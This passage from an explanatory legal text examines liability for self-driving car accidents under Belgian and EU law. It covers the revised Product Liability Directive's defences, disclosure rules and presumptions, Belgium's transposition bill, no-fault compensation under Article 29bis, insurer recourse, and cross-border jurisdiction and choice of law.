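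The revised Directive keeps the defence but extends the period for which new knowledge counts. Suppose a car reaches the market in 2027, a new testing method published in 2030 reveals that its cameras miss pedestrians in a certain light, and the car hits someone in 2031. Under the old rule, the manufacturer could rely on what was known in 2027, but under the new one it would probably also have to take account of what became known while the car was within its control.

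Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer could argue that either time is enough. The recitals do not settle the point, because recital 52 supports the stricter reading by mentioning only the period of control, but recital 59 repeats the "or". Recital 52 also refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its own engineers had not read the research.

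This defence remains hard to reconcile with the statement that manufacturers should answer for unexpected behaviour. Article 11 contains no exception for learning systems. A court could hold that the risk of unexpected behaviour was known from the start, or require that the particular defect was discoverable. EU countries can avoid the problem by excluding the defence for specific product categories, if this is proportionate and in the public interest.

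### How can a victim prove the defect?

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. If the victim is a pedestrian whom a self-driving car failed to recognise, the most useful evidence may be in the manufacturer's logs and test reports.

Article 9 of the revised Directive gives an injured claimant access to some of the manufacturer's evidence. She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a police report and camera footage. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing, and can require the manufacturer to present technical data in an understandable form. The manufacturer can also request evidence from the claimant that it needs for its defence.

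Under Article 10, the court presumes that the car was defective in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car breaches a mandatory safety requirement that serves to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This includes a car that lacks legally required equipment for logging its operation.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

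Suddenly accelerating through a red light would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but failing to notice a pedestrian in heavy rain might not. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

Article 10(4) can help when disclosure produces thousands of pages that do not explain what the software did. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the pedestrian only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The proposal that De Bruyne and Ooms discussed would also have required her to show that the product contributed to the damage, but the final text does not include this condition.

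The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, for instance by using the logs to show that the pedestrian stepped out too late for any car to stop. The presumptions make it easier for a claimant to win without a full technical explanation, but they do not make the manufacturer liable for every accident.

One successful claim may also help later victims. ALTIUS cites a European Court of Justice ruling on pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which allows a court to treat a device as defective without proof that it has the defect, if products from the same series have a potential defect. This reasoning would suit cars well, because thousands of them can run identical software. But ALTIUS considers it unclear whether the ruling extends beyond medical devices.

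De Bruyne and Ooms expect much to depend on national judges, who have to decide what is "reasonably foreseeable", "substantial", "relevant", "necessary" or "proportionate", when difficulties become "excessive", and how probable a "likely" defect must be. Courts in different countries may answer these questions differently, and the European Court of Justice can reduce the differences only as national courts refer cases to it. Judges will also need enough technical knowledge to assess how people and AI systems interact.

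### Has Belgium adopted the new rules?

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the revised Directive into national law. The Belgian government approved a preliminary draft bill on 18 July 2026, according to *Omzetting van de Europese richtlijn betreffende de aansprakelijkheid voor gebrekkige producten* (2026), a notice from the prime minister's office (FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister). The bill, which the notice describes as a partial transposition, would amend the product liability articles in the Civil Code and add an Article 877/1 to the Judicial Code, presumably for the new disclosure rules.

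Maistriaux, Vandenbussche and Hambückers (2026) reported in *Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive* that on 13 August the bill was still with the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation. It had yet to go to the Chamber of Representatives, while Germany and the Netherlands already had bills before parliament. Maistriaux and colleagues saw no sign at that stage that Belgium would miss the deadline, but less than four months remained for the advice, any revisions, the parliamentary debate and publication.

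A delay would matter for cars that reach the market after 8 December. Under general EU law, a victim cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. A Belgian court would have to interpret Articles 6.41 to 6.55 of the Civil Code in line with the revised Directive as far as possible. The court could probably treat software as a product that way, but would find it harder to read detailed presumptions into articles that do not contain them. A victim who lost a case because those presumptions were missing could try to claim compensation from the Belgian state.

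## Does motor insurance pay the victim first, and what if the accident crosses a border?

If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian or cyclist in Belgium, the car's motor insurer will usually pay first. The ordinary motor insurance act of 1989 applies because, as Dheu and colleagues point out, there is no special regime for self-driving cars. Association Henri Capitant's *Rapport belge* (2025) names Article 29bis of that act as the provision for autonomous vehicles, although parliament added it in 1994, long before such cars were on the road.

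### What the compulsory policy covers

A car may use public roads only if insurance covers the liability that may arise from it. The owner must take out this insurance unless someone else already has. FSMA's *Loi relative à l'assurance obligatoire de la responsabilité* (1989), the Belgian financial regulator's edition of the act with amendments up to March 2024, defines a motor vehicle as a land vehicle that can move by mechanical power and does not run on rails. The definition does not mention a driver, so a self-driving car needs insurance like any other. Since 2024 the act has defined the use of a vehicle as any use that fits its function as a means of transport. An empty car's trip to collect its owner should meet that definition.

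The policy must cover the liability of the owner, the driver, the passengers and anyone else who holds the car, such as a lessee. Cover for personal injury is in principle unlimited. The policy does not have to cover the manufacturer, which matters when the insurer tries to get its money back.

### Who can claim without proving fault?

Under ordinary liability insurance, the insurer pays only if one of the people it covers is liable. Article 29bis removes that condition for many victims. It took effect on 1 January 1995, and shortly before then the Belgian law paper *Een nieuwe vergoedingsregel voor bepaalde slachtoffers van verkeersongevallen* described it as an additional compensation rule for pedestrians and cyclists. Passengers can also use it. So can people on electric scooters of up to 25 kg and 25 km/h, because Article 29bis does not treat these as motor vehicles.

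The insurer owes compensation because the car was involved in the accident, even if the accident was pure chance or the driver caused it on purpose. It must also pay if the user pleads force majeure or the victim was careless. Only victims over 14 who wanted both the accident and its consequences lose their claim.

If a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian and her injuries cost her €200,000 in treatment and lost income, the car's insurer owes her the full amount, whether the cause was a camera, the software or a missing update. If a second car was involved, she can claim the whole amount from either insurer. A guarantee fund can pay if the car was uninsured.

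The insurer has to pay for her clothing but not for her broken phone. It also has to pay for a damaged hearing aid, because under the act aids that compensate for a disability count as part of the body. To recover the phone's value, she needs someone who is liable, for instance the owner as custodian of a defective car. The same insurer would then pay as the owner's liability insurer, but only once she had proved the defect.

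Article 29ter fills part of this gap. If an accident involves several vehicles and nobody can determine which one caused it, victims who clearly bear no liability can also recover losses that Article 29bis leaves out. If two self-driving cars collide and nobody can tell from their logs which one was responsible, the pedestrian could claim for her phone as well.

### Is the person in a driverless car a driver?

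Drivers cannot claim under Article 29bis for their own injuries, but they can claim as the relative of another victim. A father who was driving when his daughter died in the back seat can claim for that loss, unless he caused the damage intentionally, but not for his own broken ribs.

This exclusion is harsh for someone who supervises a self-driving car. Suppose the car swerves into a wall and injures both the user and a friend in the back seat. The friend only has to prove that the car was involved, while the user, if she counts as the driver, has to find someone who is liable. If she owns the car, she is normally its custodian too and cannot claim against herself. That leaves the manufacturer, and she would have to prove a defect. She can avoid this problem by buying separate driver insurance, but the act does not require it.

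The law is less clear about a car that needs no supervision. FSMA's text of the act does not define "driver". The Highway Code's definition, a person who steers the vehicle, does not fit someone who only enters a destination. Altius' *Autonomous vehicles and insurance* (2019) predicts that drivers will become "mere passengers in their own car" and suggests that they should probably receive compensation when hardware or software fails. It presents this as an opportunity for new insurance products, not as an interpretation of Article 29bis.

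A court could reach a similar result under the existing text. The article excludes the driver, not the owner or the person who bought the policy. Someone alone in a car without a steering wheel has no more influence on the journey than a taxi passenger, so it would be odd to refuse her compensation because the car had no human driver. On this reading, an owner riding in such a car could claim for her injuries from her own motor insurer.

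The opposite view is that whoever switches the system on remains the driver. German road traffic law takes this approach for automated systems that a person must be ready to take over from. It makes sense where the person still has a driving task, but makes much less sense where the car has no controls or an operator supervises it from a control room. The hardest case is a car that drives itself on the motorway and then prompts the user to take over. The user might be a passenger for an hour and become the driver ten seconds before the crash. Her right to compensation would then depend on exactly when the handover took place, the kind of dispute that other victims avoid under Article 29bis.

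### Can the insurer recover the money?

After paying, the insurer takes over the victim's rights against third parties who are liable under ordinary law. In the pedestrian's case, these could be the carmaker, the software developer or a sensor supplier. The insurer gets no better claim than she had, so if it sues the carmaker under the product liability rules, it has to prove the defect and the causal link. The revised Directive allows someone who has taken over a victim's rights to bring the claim, so the insurer should be able to use the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

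An insurer is better placed than a pedestrian to do this because it can pay for technical experts and compare accidents involving the same software. But it also bears the risk of losing. It cannot recover the €200,000 from the carmaker if the carmaker shows that there was no defect, or if the claim has expired because the car is too old.

The insurer may also recover only part of what it paid. In the earlier example, where nobody knew which of four mistakes had caused the accident, the user's share was €30,000. The motor policy covers the user, so the insurer could recover at most €170,000 from the others, and only €90,000 if the software developer was bankrupt.

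Much of the growth in product liability that De Bruyne and Werbrouck expected may therefore consist of disputes between insurers and producers. If insurers find these claims too expensive to pursue, car owners will pay for producers' defects through their premiums.

In *L'impact de l'essor de la voiture autonome sur le secteur des assurances*, a recent master's thesis at the University of Liège, Thomas considers compulsory liability insurance for producers, possibly with a guarantee fund for technological risks. Thomas expects consumers to bear the cost, because producers would include it in the price of the car. But the price would also reflect how safe a producer's cars are, which gives the producer a reason to improve them.

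### Should insurance simply cover everyone in the car?

Another option is direct insurance, in which people claim from the insurer of the vehicle they were in, whoever caused the accident. This would go further than Article 29bis because it can cover the driver. Dutch lawyers were already debating the idea in the 1960s. Van Wees (2016) returned to it in *Zelfrijdende auto's, aansprakelijkheid en verzekering* because liability rules that focus on the driver's conduct fit automated cars badly.

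The main argument for direct insurance is that it avoids disputes about fault. Victims get their money sooner, and insurers spend less on handling claims. According to van Wees, research also indicates that people recover better when they don't have to fight an opponent's insurer.

The main argument against it is cost, since more people can claim. The explanatory memorandum to a Dutch bill of 1997 estimated that premiums would rise by 44 to 52% if nearly all traffic victims received compensation in nearly all circumstances. The increase would probably be smaller in Belgium, where Article 29bis already covers pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, and van Wees notes that safer cars could offset it. But the Dutch figures are old, and nobody yet knows how much automation will reduce claims.

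Critics also object that the party who caused the accident may not have to pay. Van Wees answers that insurers can still settle the costs among themselves afterwards, and need not do so case by case. For self-driving cars, that answer works only if producers or their insurers take part in the settlement.

### Which courts can hear a cross-border case?

In De Bruyne and Vanleenhove's main example, a Croatian who lives in Zagreb is driving in Berlin when an autonomous car hits his car from behind. The autonomous car belongs to a Frenchman who lives in Paris. Its camera malfunctioned, and a Swedish company had built it in a factory in Ghent.

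The EU's Brussels Ibis Regulation determines which country's courts can hear the case. The victim can always sue in the defendant's home country. For a tort claim, the victim can also sue where the damage occurred or where the event that caused it took place. In *Kainz* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that for a defective product, that event takes place where the product was made. A Belgian court could therefore hear a dispute about a crash in Berlin if the product was made in Belgium.

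Different rules apply to insurers because the regulation protects the weaker party. EU law lets traffic accident victims claim directly from the car's liability insurer, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2007 that they can do so in their home courts. The table assumes that the French car has a French insurer.

| Defendant | Courts open to the Croatian driver |
|---|---|
| Owner of the car | France (owner's home) or Berlin (accident) |
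| Manufacturer | Sweden (company's home), Berlin (accident) or Ghent (factory) |
| Motor insurer | France (insurer's home), Berlin (accident) or Zagreb (victim's home) |

De Bruyne and Vanleenhove consider the manufacturer a more viable defendant than the owner because it has more money, but they note that in practice victims usually claim from the insurer. Claiming from the insurer seems better for the Croatian driver, since he can stay in Zagreb and use a procedure he knows. The regulation in principle applies only to defendants based in the EU, so it would not give him a court in which to sue a developer of self-driving software in California.

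### Which country's law will the court apply?

A court in Zagreb may have to apply another country's law. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, unless the victim and the person liable live in the same country, whose law then applies. For product liability, courts usually start with the law of the country where the victim lives, if the producer markets the same type of product there.

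Some EU countries also belong to older Hague conventions, which take precedence over Rome II. When De Bruyne and Vanleenhove wrote, thirteen EU countries, including Belgium, France, Spain and Croatia, applied the 1971 convention on traffic accidents. Seven, including France, Spain and Croatia, applied the 1973 convention on product liability. The 1971 convention also applies the law of the place of the accident by default, but in some cases it applies the law of the country where the car is registered instead.

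In the Berlin accident, this difference probably has no effect. Under Rome II, a German court would apply German law. Courts in France and Croatia would apply the 1971 convention, which also points to German law if the two cars were registered in different countries. For the claim against the manufacturer, the courts in Sweden, Berlin and Ghent all use Rome II. They would apply Croatian law if the company sells that type of car in Croatia.

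De Bruyne and Vanleenhove use another accident to show the conflict between Rome II and the 1971 convention. A Frenchman and a Spaniard are travelling through Germany in the Frenchman's autonomous car, which is registered in France. The car malfunctions in Munich and hits a wall, injuring the Spaniard. If he sues the Frenchman in Munich, the court applies German law under Rome II. If he sues in France, the court applies French law under the 1971 convention, because he is a passenger who does not live in the country of the accident. He could also sue the insurer at home in Spain, where the convention would also lead to French law. His compensation may depend on where he files the claim.

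De Bruyne and Vanleenhove acknowledge that ordinary cars raise the same problem, but they expect it to occur more often with self-driving cars because more victims will sue producers. One solution they discuss is to copy the convention's rules on traffic accidents into Rome II. Another is to give Rome II precedence when everyone involved lives in the EU, but that would require renegotiating the convention. The first seems easier, since the EU can amend its own regulation without other countries' agreement.

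The EU had made neither change when the European Commission published its review of Rome II in January 2025, so the conflict remained. The conflict should gradually matter less for product claims, because the revised Directive makes national rules on defects and proof more alike for the cars it covers. National law still governs the liability of owners and drivers, and the choice of court can change the result of those claims.
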